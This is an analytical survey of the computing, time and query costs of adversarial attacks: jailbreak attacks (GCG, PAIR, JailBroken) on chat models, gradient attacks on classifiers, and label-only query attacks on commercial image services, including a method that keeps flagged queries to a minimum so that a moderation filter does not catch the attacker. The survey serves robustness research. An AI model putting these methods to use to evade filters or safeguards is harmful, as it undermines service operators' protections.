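Researchers usually judge an attack by how small a change it needs, and ignore how long it takes. Sheatsley and colleagues considered this unrealistic, remarking that an attack that takes days would be of little use in real time. They proposed a budget that covers both:

budget = size of the change + *θ* × computing time

The weight *θ* measures how much the attacker cares about time. At *θ* = 0 time doesn't count, as in the usual comparisons. At *θ* = 2 a unit of time counts twice as much as a unit of change. There is no natural value for *θ*, so a range from 0 to 2 was tried.

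To get enough attacks to compare, they split eight known attacks into components and recombined them. Each attack uses one of four measures of the model's error, one of three ways of weighting the gradients of different classes, one of three measures of distance and one of four rules for taking steps. It can also start from a random point, use a technique from the Carlini-Wagner attack that keeps pixel values in their valid range, or do both. These options give 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. They ran untargeted versions of the attacks on seven datasets, which included network traffic and malware as well as images.

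No attack was best at every budget, so the researchers compared each one with a hypothetical attacker who always picks the best of the 576 attacks for the given budget.

How much time affected the ranking of attacks depended on how distance was measured. On MNIST, when the limit was on the largest change to any pixel, the attacks that did well with time ignored also did well when time counted heavily, so an attacker in a hurry would have little reason to switch methods. Giving weight to time altered the ranking considerably when distance was the number of pixels changed, and more gradually when it was the square root of the summed squared changes.

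Sheatsley and colleagues ran each of the 576 attacks for 1,000 steps to be thorough, but the vast majority stopped improving in under 100.

Some well-known attack components performed poorly. The Carlini-Wagner technique for keeping pixels in range was a disadvantage in all 86 statistically significant comparisons involving it. Random starting points helped in 51 of 83 such comparisons, but they worked badly when the budget limited the number of changed pixels, because a random start changes most of the picture before the attack begins.

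On MNIST, measured by root-of-squares, 68 other attacks needed a smaller change than Carlini-Wagner to bring the model's accuracy below 1%, and the best needed only half as much. DeepFool never got accuracy below 1%, although it fooled the model on most pictures with very small changes. It also left some pictures unsolved on CIFAR-10, where it was very fast. Sheatsley and colleagues took DeepFool's MNIST result as a reason to distrust the 1% test, because the test ranks an attack by the few pictures it can't solve.

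### Attacks under an equal budget

Comparing attacks is difficult when one has taken 40 steps and another 90,000. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, limiting each to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model in total, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It stopped any attack that reached the limit and kept the smallest successful change found up to that point.

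They scored each attack by what they call optimality, which compares its changes with the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each picture. An attack that matched the smallest change on every picture would score 100%, and larger changes lower the score. The table gives some CIFAR-10 results with the root-of-squares measure, averaged over five models, one of them undefended. The times are relative to the attack in the top row.

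| Attack | Optimality | Passes used | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9% | 1,996 | 1 |
| APGD | 92.9% | 1,530 | 2.6 |
| APGD, aimed at several wrong classes in turn | 92.2% | 1,004 | 2.3 |
| FMN | 90.8% | 1,996 | 1 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox version | 40.6% | 511 | 0.08 |
| One gradient step | 37.9% | 61 | 0.1 |
| DeepFool, ART version | 32.3% | 1,610 | 1.1 |

DDN (decoupled direction and norm) and FMN (fast minimum-norm) save work by adjusting the limit on the size of the change as they go. They tighten it after a step that fools the model and loosen it after one that doesn't. One run of 1,000 steps can then find a nearly minimal change, without the repeated searches that can bring Carlini-Wagner to about 90,000 steps.

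APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size, matched DDN with fewer passes but took more than twice as long. Cinà and colleagues saw a similar gap on ImageNet under another measure of distance, and attributed it to how the program was written and to the additional search for a limit. Even the one-step method needed 61 passes here, because it has to be run repeatedly to find the smallest limit at which it works.

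The two rows for DeepFool come from different software libraries. The ART version took about 15 times as long as the Foolbox version and found worse solutions. APGD had a similar problem under a measure that adds up the sizes of all the changes. Its original program scored 90.9%, while the ART version scored 26%. The ART version made five random starts instead of one, so it exhausted its allowance before trying smaller changes. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues conclude in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that people should check an implementation before relying on it. A long running time may also be due to the software rather than the attack.

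No attack scored 100%, because different attacks do best on different pictures. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) examined how best to divide a fixed number of passes among several attacks. Its program starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the run with the largest expected gain per pass. The researchers built combinations of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes using 17 models, then tested them on 13 others. All 30 models had been trained to resist attacks, so they were harder targets than the undefended classifier of 2019.

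Tripling the number of passes allowed, from 4,000 to 12,000, made little difference. Scionis and colleagues' optimality scores compare each combination with the full pool of attacks they had available. For three of their four measures of distance, the increase raised the score by less than 2 percentage points in 38 of 39 comparisons on the 13 test models. Most scores were already above 97% at 4,000 passes. When the limit applied to the largest change in any pixel, repeating attacks from new starting points took up 1,800 of the 4,000 passes and 8,700 of the 12,000.

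AutoAttack, the usual test for new defences, runs a fixed series of four attacks, which took up to 7,566 passes at a single limit. With the root-of-squares measure, the 4,000-pass combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test models, judged over the whole range of limits.

At the speed assumed for ResNet-18 in the earlier example, 12,000 passes take about 22 seconds per picture. Scionis and colleagues used the 12,000-pass combinations to rank all 30 models, testing each model on 1,000 pictures under each of four measures of distance. Running those 120,000 attacks one after another at 22 seconds each would take about a month. Their actual running time must have been quite different, because their networks were mostly larger and they processed 100 to 500 pictures at once on an H100.

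## Does a larger model take more computing to fool?

In the two main studies that counted FLOP, larger models took more computing to fool, mostly because each step of the attack took more. Every step runs the model, so a step on a model with ten times as many parameters takes about ten times as much computing. A larger model might also require more steps.

Suppose an attack takes 15 times as much computing on a model with 10 billion parameters as on one with 1 billion. Each step takes 10 times as much computing on the larger model, and so does every ordinary use by the model's owner. The remaining factor of 1.5 means that the attack needed 50% more steps, and only this part shows that the larger model is harder to fool.

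### Text classifiers of very different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested classifiers whose sizes differed by a factor of about 1,500. They built the classifiers from two families of downloadable language models. Pythia comes in ten sizes, all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens of text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is more capable, and they used its models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced the part of each model that picks the next token with one that picks between two classes, then trained the result on 20,000 examples of a task. The Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

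The six tasks were to decide whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two conversations showed a more helpful assistant, which showed a more harmless one, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. Even the smallest Pythia model labelled 98% of the emails correctly, compared with 99% for the largest. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand, which excluded a small model's ordinary mistakes.

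All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. RandomToken adds ten random tokens and tries up to 1,280 such strings. GCG also adds ten tokens, and here it tried 128 replacements per step. BEAST adds 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the best seven of 49 candidates after each addition.

When the number of attack steps was fixed, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. Ten GCG steps fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on spam, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the word-length task. The larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam.

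Howe and colleagues also counted how many steps an attack needed to reach a given success rate. They report that attacks on larger Pythia models "consistently" needed more steps, although the spam result suggests that this is an overall trend with exceptions. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number. In both families, attacks on larger models always took more FLOP. So for Qwen2.5, nearly all of the extra computing came from each step requiring more of it.

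Many of their charts show attack computing as a share of the computing that went into training the original language model. For Pythia, this cancels out the effect of size on the cost of a step. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so with 300 billion tokens it comes to

6 × 300 billion × parameters = 1.8 × 10¹² × parameters

The computing for an attack step is also proportional to the number of parameters, so the same number of steps on the same text takes the same share of the training computing at every size. A larger model therefore takes a larger share only if it needs more steps. The same share is still far more computing for a larger model. A millionth of the training computing is 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP for the smallest Pythia classifier and 2.1 × 10¹⁶ for the largest. At the speed assumed earlier for text, 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, that is about 0.3 seconds and 7 minutes.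 The smallest model would probably take longer, because it is too small to use the card's full speed.

The comparison is less reliable for Qwen2.5 because Alibaba hasn't published the number of training tokens for each size. Howe and colleagues estimated 18 trillion for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others, so the same number of steps would take a smaller share of pretraining compute on the smallest model. A bug in their code also undercounted FLOP for the largest Pythia model. They corrected it by assuming that each step took the same share of pretraining compute as the other models' steps, so its compute per step is an assumption.

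### More steps, more successes

The success rate rose smoothly as the attacker spent more. If *p* is the success rate and *C* is the attack computing, the results roughly follow

log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* · log₁₀(*C*) + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants for a given model, task and attack. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, so a success rate of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If *a* is 1, doubling the computing doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which is a success rate of 18%. Doubling it again gives 31%. The same doubling adds much less near the top, where it takes a success rate of 90% to 95%.

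A smaller *a* means the attacker gains less from each doubling. Larger Pythia models usually had a smaller *a* under GCG on spam, film reviews and the two conversation tasks. Size hardly affected *a* on the password and word-length tasks. The trend sometimes reversed under other attacks. With BEAST on spam, for example, the attacker gained more from extra computing against larger models.

This curve has no obvious point at which an attack starts to work, so the computing it takes to fool the model depends on the chosen success rate. Comparing two model sizes at 10% success can give a different answer from comparing them at 90%.

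### Size combined with adversarial training

These classifiers had not been trained to resist attacks, which is unrealistic for a filter that people will try to get past. Howe and colleagues therefore added adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial inputs. In each round they attacked 200 examples with GCG, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and ordinary data. They lengthened the attack from 8 steps to 64 during training.

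After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate, but each round took so much more computing that they still needed more FLOP in total.

Larger models were better at resisting an attack that differed from the one used in training. When the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens inserted at the beginning. That attack also took much more computing, because a program can reuse stored results only for the text before the first changed token. Howe and colleagues had enough computing to run it only once per setting. The computing an attack takes can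 therefore depend on where the tokens are added as well as on the size of the model.

### What happens when both sides spend more

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted one line for each model size. The horizontal axis is the computing the defender has spent on adversarial training. The vertical axis is the computing an attacker then needs per input to reach a 2% success rate with GCG. Both axes are logarithmic, which means that a doubling covers the same distance anywhere on the chart. A straight line on such a chart has the form

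attack computing = *k* × (defence computing)ˢ

where *s* is the slope and *k* is a constant. At a slope of 1, every doubling by the defender forces the attacker to double as well. The slopes were below 1 at every size they studied, so the attacker could keep the 2% rate by adding proportionally less computing than the defender. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who spends four times as much forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. The slopes were worse still for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

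Even with a slope below 1, the attacker may use more computing overall than the defender, because training is done once and covers every later input, while the attacker needs more computing for each one. At a 2% success rate, an attacker would also need about 50 attempts for each success. This could suit a spammer with thousands of messages, but someone who needs one particular message to get through would have to use enough computing to reach a much higher success rate.

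The lines for larger models are higher and further to the left, so the attacker needs more computing to overcome the same amount of defence computing. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computing than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it is a long extrapolation from one attack, one kind of defence and models of up to 12 billion parameters.

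A later analysis of their data gives some support for the trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) calculated how much defence computing it took to bring the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack on spam below 10%. Across eight Pythia sizes, this amount grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.6. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much defence computing. The 128-step attack takes ten times as much computing on that model, so the attacker's computing grows faster than the defender's.

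The exponent of 0.6 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78, and it may be too low. Howe and colleagues trained smaller models for more rounds and strengthened the attack more slowly. Canale thinks this probably inflated the amount of computing needed to defend them. Among the four smallest models, which had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but its interval included zero.

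Howe and colleagues report that adversarial training with 0.001% of the original training computing cut the success rate of one attack on spam from 50% to under 10%. Canale found that getting below 10% took far more, about 0.3% for the smallest model and 0.03% for one with 2.6 billion parameters. The two tests may have used attacks of different strength. The 0.001% may also be a mistake for a fraction of 0.001, which is 0.1% and would fall within Canale's range.

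### Chat models

Howe and colleagues used classifiers partly because success is easy to recognise, as when the label on an email changes from "spam" to "not spam". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that success is no longer clear when a language model writes free text. Whether a reply is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, and researchers usually leave the decision to another language model. Such judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful, and an attack may fool the judge as well as the target. Rando and colleagues add that people still find better attacks on language models by hand than automated methods do, so an attacker could succeed with less computing than an automated attack needs.

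With that caution, Ehghaghi and colleagues offer the most direct measurements for chat models. They ran GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, an attack that picks from a fixed set of templates and does no search. Each attack had up to ten steps on each of 200 requests, and the researchers repeated everything ten times. They recorded the average computing per request at the point where at least half the requests had succeeded. For three sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of FLOP, the results were:

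| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The largest total is about eight seconds of arithmetic at the speed assumed for text, though real programs take longer.

The largest model had about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. If a GCG step also took 15 times as much computing, the 20-fold rise in computing would mean only about a third more steps. This estimate is rough because the researchers checked results only after 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps. Still, most of the increase probably comes from each step taking more computing, much as Howe and colleagues found for the same model family.

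Success rates are a better measure of whether the larger models were harder to fool. Greater size gave some protection against GCG, the gradient attack, and very little against JailBroken and PAIR. After ten steps, GCG had succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest model and 73% against the largest. JailBroken's success rate fell only from 99% to 94%, and PAIR's from 99% to 97%.

### A problem with the judge

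The totals in the table don't fit the formula that Ehghaghi and colleagues give for them. The formula includes the computing for the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, which they say read about 2,000 tokens each time. Using the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is

2 × 8 billion × 2,000 = 32 trillion FLOP

for every reply. This is more than the entire 20.0 trillion for GCG on the smallest model, and almost four times the 8.2 trillion for JailBroken.

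Leaving out the judge doesn't solve the problem. A 250-token reply from a model with 0.5 billion parameters takes 0.25 trillion FLOP, so even ten replies take only 2.5 trillion. The totals seem to include the judge, but with less computing. A judge that read 500 tokens would take 8 trillion FLOP, almost exactly JailBroken's total. Since 2,000 characters of English text make about 500 tokens, the published lengths may be in characters.

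If this is right, nearly all of JailBroken's 8.2 trillion went on the judge, which takes the same computing whatever model is under attack. Real attackers can read the replies themselves. Without the judge, each attempt on the largest model would take about 14 times as much computing as on the smallest, so the 2.8-fold rise would greatly understate how much model size affects the computing an attacker needs. The conclusion that size greatly increases the computing for GCG but barely affects JailBroken would then come partly from including the judge in the totals. The estimate for GCG would also change, because if both its totals include the same fixed amount of computing, the computing per step rose by less than 15 times and the number of steps by more than a third.

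### Training can matter as much as size

Models of the same size differed greatly in how much computing they took to fool. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu3, a model with 8 billion parameters, from successive stages of its training. The first version had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and GCG reached 50% success on it with an average of 59.3 trillion FLOP. That is less than a single GCG step should take on a model this large, so many requests probably succeeded before the search began. After the next stage, which trained the model on example conversations, GCG did not reach 50% within ten steps. The last two stages weakened this protection, and GCG needed 521.2 trillion FLOP after the third stage and 503.6 trillion after the fourth.

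Safety training could also make a model easier to fool with some attacks, even as it made others take more computing. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training, and found that JailBroken's total rose from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion and PAIR's from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion. But GCG's success rate also rose, from 36% of requests to 67%. They think this is because the extra training used attacks in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in it. Against the version with extra safety training, JailBroken's total varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

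An attacker can also avoid the computing a large model needs by searching on a small one. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG on one model and tried the results on Qwen3-8B, where 15% of requests succeeded. The rate levelled off early, so extra computing on the first model would probably not have helped much.

The paper names two different first models: Tulu3-8B, in its third version, in the methods section, and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters in the results. A search on the Tulu model would save no computing, because that model is about as large as the target. Qwen2.5 is probably correct, because the transferred attack is reported to have almost five times as much success per FLOP as a direct attack on that Tulu model. This could hardly be true if the search had been run on the Tulu model, since the direct attack succeeded on 52% of requests and the same amount of computing could not even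 double that rate.

Most of these patterns appeared again on a second set of 100 requests, where GCG's total was 19.8 times as high for the largest Qwen2.5 model as for the smallest. The second set shares some requests with the first, so it isn't a fully independent test. Both tests used small models and attacks of ten steps, while the original version of GCG ran 500. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't adapt their attacks to each model's defences. Adapting them would probably have lowered the totals.

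### Image models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image classifiers with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. The attack success rate was on average 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models had usually been trained on more images too, but when the researchers estimated the two effects separately, the drop associated with size was still 12.5 points.

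That test changed the pictures with ready-made methods, such as shifting the colours, covering part of the picture with a pattern, or adding blur. Nobody searched for the change that would do the most damage to a particular model. The results are therefore little help in estimating how many gradient steps an attack would need, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks to future work.

The most robust model in their comparison was the largest version of DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta. The changes, such as blur and odd colours, fooled it only 10.3% of the time. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reports deliberate attacks on three smaller DINOv2 models, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. The models had to find pictures matching a given one, and every attack reduced accuracy to below 1.6% at every size. The largest of the three normally scored about 89%. Resistance to blur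 and odd colours evidently gave these models no protection against an attacker who searches for a weakness.

Size did help once the models had a defence. *Dithering Defense* reduces each picture to a few brightness levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. This disrupts the attacker's small changes, and it worked better on larger models. One setting lowered the smallest model's score on unaltered pictures by 7.3 points, but the largest model's by only 0.3. Larger text classifiers likewise gained more from each round of adversarial training, although the two defences have little else in common.

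### Much larger models

None of these studies measured how the computing for a gradient attack grows on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but the computing per step is easy to estimate. The 500-step GCG search on Llama 3.1 8B took an estimated 55 minutes on one card. A model with a trillion parameters, all active for every token, would take 133 times as much computing. The same search would need about 122 GPU-hours, or five days on one card, and cost about $170 at the earlier price of $1.39 per hour.

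However, the model wouldn't fit on one card. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 2,000 gigabytes, and an RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the attacker would need at least 63 cards. If the cards shared the work perfectly, the search would finish in about two hours. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which would reduce the computing but not the memory. The estimate also assumes that 500 steps would be enough, which is hard to predict from the results for small models.

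## What does it cost when the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs?

Many models run only on their owner's servers, where an attacker can query them but can't compute a gradient. Most attacks instead use the answers to many queries to construct a substitute for the gradient. The owner's hardware does nearly all the computing, so the attacker mainly needs queries, and how long the attack takes depends on how fast the service answers.

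### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can see the model's scores can still measure the gradient one value at a time, by making that value slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and comparing the results:

gradient at value *i* ≈ [*L*(*x* + *h* · *e*ᵢ) − *L*(*x* − *h* · *e*ᵢ)] / 2*h*

Here *L* is the model's error, which the attacker calculates from the scores, *h* is a small amount, and *e*ᵢ is a pattern that is 1 at value *i* and 0 everywhere else. If "stop sign" scores 0.898 when a pixel is slightly brighter and 0.902 when it is slightly darker, brightening that pixel helps the attacker.

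Estimating a gradient one value at a time takes two queries per value. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries. An attack with 100 gradient steps would need almost 54 million. If the attacker has a copy of the model, computing each gradient on it takes about as much computing as three queries.

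A rough gradient is usually good enough, and random directions provide one much more cheaply. The attacker adds faint random noise to the whole picture and reads the score of the wanted class, then subtracts the same noise and reads it again. If the score is higher the first time, the noise pattern points partly in a useful direction. Averaging many patterns, weighted by the scores, gives an estimate for all the values together:

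gradient ≈ (1 / *nσ*) · Σ *F*(*x* + *σr*ᵢ) · *r*ᵢ

where *F* is the score, *r*ᵢ is a noise pattern, *σ* is its strength and *n* is the number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues set *n* to 50, or 25 patterns that they each added once and subtracted once. That is about a ten-thousandth of the queries needed to measure every value separately.

An attack can work with a rough gradient, so twenty-five patterns can be enough even though they can't capture all 268,203 separate values. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results in which attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time with the correct sign for only the largest 20% to 30% of the gradient's entries. Ilyas and colleagues used their rough gradients for targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each value by at most about 13 brightness levels out of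 255. The attacks succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures with a median of 11,650 queries, or about 233 gradient steps.

An attacker can also save queries by changing several values together. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues divided the values of each picture into random groups of eight and measured one average gradient per group. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so this reduced the number of queries per gradient from 6,144 to 768. The smaller MNIST pictures needed about 200. The table gives their results for untargeted attacks on a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, with a limit of 8 brightness levels.

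| Attack | Queries | Time per picture | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, every value measured | 6,144 | 3.3 seconds | 86.0% |
| One step, groups of eight | 768 | 0.43 seconds | 66.8% |
| Ten steps, every value measured | 61,440 | 32.1 seconds | 100% |
| Ten steps, groups of eight | 7,680 | 4.2 seconds | 99.0% |
| Random directions | 7,680 | 8.7 seconds | 88.0% |
| Particle swarm | 7,700 | 67.3 seconds | 89.2% |

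The particle swarm is a form of random search and doesn't estimate a gradient. Many altered copies of the picture move around within the limit, each drawn towards the best ones found so far. It used about as many queries as the ten-step attack with groups but took 16 times as long, so most of that time must have gone to running the attacker's own program.

Grouping worked much less well for single-step targeted attacks, which produced the chosen class for only about a fifth of the pictures. With ten steps, the success rate was 97% on this network and 94% on a wider one.

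These times come from a model on the researchers' own GPU, which processed about 1,800 queries per second. Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked a commercial Clarifai service that detects pictures unsuitable for work. The attack took around 200 queries and roughly a minute per picture, or about three queries per second. It succeeded on 20 of the 21 pictures they chose, a small sample.

### When the service shows only a label

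Many services return less than a full list of scores. Ilyas and colleagues compared three cases, always with a randomly chosen target class:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,650 |
| The top label and its score | 93.7% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.8 million |

If the attacker can see only the top class's score, they can't see the target class's score until it becomes the top class. So the attack starts from a picture that already belongs to the target class, such as a photograph of a dog, and gradually blends in the original picture while keeping "dog" as the top class.

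Without scores, the attacker can't see the effect of most small changes, because the label stays the same. Ilyas and colleagues made a substitute score by sending 50 copies of the picture with different faint noise and counting how many still got the target label. Each gradient estimate needed 50 such scores, or 2,500 queries, which explains most of the jump from about 50,000 queries to 2.8 million. They tested this case on only 100 pictures. They also describe a cut-off of a million queries per picture, which can't have applied here if the median was 2.8 million.

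They used the second method against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures. Google's scores didn't add up to one, the number of labels varied from picture to picture, and no complete list of labels was available. Starting from a photograph of a dog, the attack produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers but had "dog" as its top label, at 91%. Pixels changed by up to about 25 brightness levels. The paper doesn't report how many queries this took, so the test shows only that the attack was possible.

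Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries because they stay close to the boundary between two classes. Near the boundary, even a small change can flip the label, so each answer is informative. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe a pattern that most of these attacks share:

1. Take a picture that the model already puts in another class, and find the boundary on the line between it and the original. The attacker tests the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. Ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the distance.
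2. Test small random changes around that boundary point. Each label shows which side of the boundary a change leads to, and averaging the changes gives a direction that leads further into the wrong class.
3. Move in that direction, then find the boundary again, closer to the original. Repeat until the change is within the limit.

RayS, an attack from 2020, replaces the second step with a simple search. It raises or lowers every value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to find a good pattern of plus and minus signs. RayS starts with all plus signs and finds the smallest amount that fools the model. It then flips the signs in one half of the picture and keeps the flip if a smaller amount now fools the model. After trying both halves, it moves on to quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

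The first boundary attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, RayS needed a median of 328 queries to fool an ImageNet classifier with a typical change of 8 brightness levels. This attack was untargeted, so its query count isn't directly comparable with the 2.8 million above.

### The best recent attacks

Liu and colleagues improved on RayS by choosing the starting pattern from the picture's own statistics, which takes no queries, and by flipping patches whose signs already agree instead of equal blocks. They tested the attack on 200 ImageNet pictures, with changes limited to about 13 brightness levels. It fooled the model on 55% of the pictures within 50 queries, 92% within 500 and all of them within 3,000. The median was 39 queries and the average was 180, because a few pictures took far more than the rest.

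The same attack took a median of 103 queries and an average of 1,555 against CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions. The researchers report that it typically needed only 10 to 20 queries on four commercial services, including Google Cloud Vision. Any wrong label counted as a success there, so the task was much easier than getting a picture of skiers labeled as a dog.

Choosing the class still takes many more queries. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, present a targeted label-only attack that outperformed five others. Its success rates on undefended models were:

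| Query limit | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14.4% | 2.3% | 17.1% |
| 1,000 | 31.3% | 5.3% | 24.6% |
| 3,000 | 69.5% | 21.6% | 35.6% |
| 5,000 | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |

The ImageNet results look better than they should next to the others because the limit there was 51 brightness levels, versus about 8 for the smaller pictures. The ImageNet limit was also four times the one Ilyas and colleagues used, so comparing the two papers doesn't show how much targeted attacks have improved since 2018.

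Much of the difficulty is in finding any pattern that leads to the target class. When Yuan and colleagues derived a pattern from an unrelated photograph, it reached a randomly chosen ImageNet class 0.5% of the time, at any strength. Using a photograph of the target class raised this to 10.1%. With 30 such photographs, the attack succeeded on 50.9% of ImageNet pictures within 1,000 queries, compared with 40.2% within 5,000 queries when it used one. Photographs of most everyday objects are easy to find, so an attacker can often save thousands of queries this way.

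Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, report needing fewer queries than 13 earlier attacks, but still call the number "prohibitive" for practical use. Liu and colleagues' median of 39 queries comes from an attack with a different aim. It stops at any change within a fairly loose limit, while Xu and colleagues look for the smallest change under the root-of-squares measure. As with white-box attacks, the attack takes so much work because it searches for the smallest change.

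Recent query counts for score-based attacks are harder to find. But an attacker who can see scores can also ignore them, so a good score-based attack should need no more queries than a label-only attack on the same task.

### Waiting and paying

Querying a remote service takes the attacker almost no computing, but it takes time. The table shows how long some of these attacks would take at two speeds. Its prices use the rate that Ilyas and colleagues quote for Clarifai in 2018, at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, and ignore the free allowance. Current prices may be quite different.

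| Task | Queries | At ten per second | At one per second | Price at the 2018 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class, label only (2026) | 39 | 4 seconds | 39 seconds | $0.09 |
| Chosen class, all scores (2018) | 11,650 | 19 minutes | 3.2 hours | $28 |
| Chosen class, top score (2018) | 49,624 | 1.4 hours | 13.8 hours | $119 |
| One gradient, value by value | 536,406 | 14.9 hours | 6.2 days | $1,287 |
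| A round million | 1,000,000 | 27.8 hours | 11.6 days | $2,400 |
| Chosen class, label only (2018) | 2.8 million | 3.2 days | 32 days | $6,720 |

So an attack on one picture can take weeks, even though the attacker's computer is idle for nearly all of that time. The GPU that Bhagoji and colleagues used could answer a million queries about tiny pictures in roughly nine minutes. At one query per second, a million queries take about eleven and a half days, and a faster GPU wouldn't shorten the wait.

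Sending queries in parallel speeds up some attacks. The 50 noisy pictures for one gradient estimate don't depend on each other, so an attacker can send them all at once if the service allows it. Searching for a boundary is slower because each query depends on the answer to the previous one.

Some limits are much stricter than one query per second. Debenedetti and colleagues report that X, formerly Twitter, allowed 2,400 posts per day in 2023. If every query had to be a post from the same account, 11,650 queries would take almost five days, and 2.8 million would take more than three years. The median attack by Liu and colleagues would finish well within a day.

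The price per query also matters little for the easiest attacks, since 39 queries would cost less than a dollar even at ten times the 2018 rate. But the 2.8 million queries would cost $6,720 at the 2018 rate, while an attacker with a copy of the model can make a small adversarial picture for about a hundredth of a cent.

### Queries that raise an alarm

All these prices treat every query alike. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for models whose job is to catch something, such as a filter for nude pictures on a social network. An upload that passes the filter costs the attacker almost nothing, but one that the filter flags may get the account suspended. They propose counting the two separately:

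cost = total queries × *c*₀ + flagged queries × *c*₁

where *c*₀ is the basic cost of any query and *c*₁ is the much higher extra cost of being flagged.

They then counted both for existing untargeted attacks on ImageNet. Because ImageNet has no forbidden content, they treated a query as flagged whenever the model still classified the image as its original class.

| Attack | Measure of change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
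|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Root of squares | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Root of squares | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Root of squares | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Root of squares | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half the queries were flagged in every case, because an attack that follows the boundary keeps landing on both sides of it. Repeated halving finds the boundary quickly, but about half its queries are flagged. An attacker can instead start on the safe side and move towards the original picture in small steps until a query is flagged. Finding the boundary to within a thousandth can then take up to 1,000 queries, but only one of them is flagged. The paper's title refers to a puzzle with the same structure, which is to find the highest floor from which an egg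 survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

A compromise is to take large steps first and then small ones within the last large step. This needs at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

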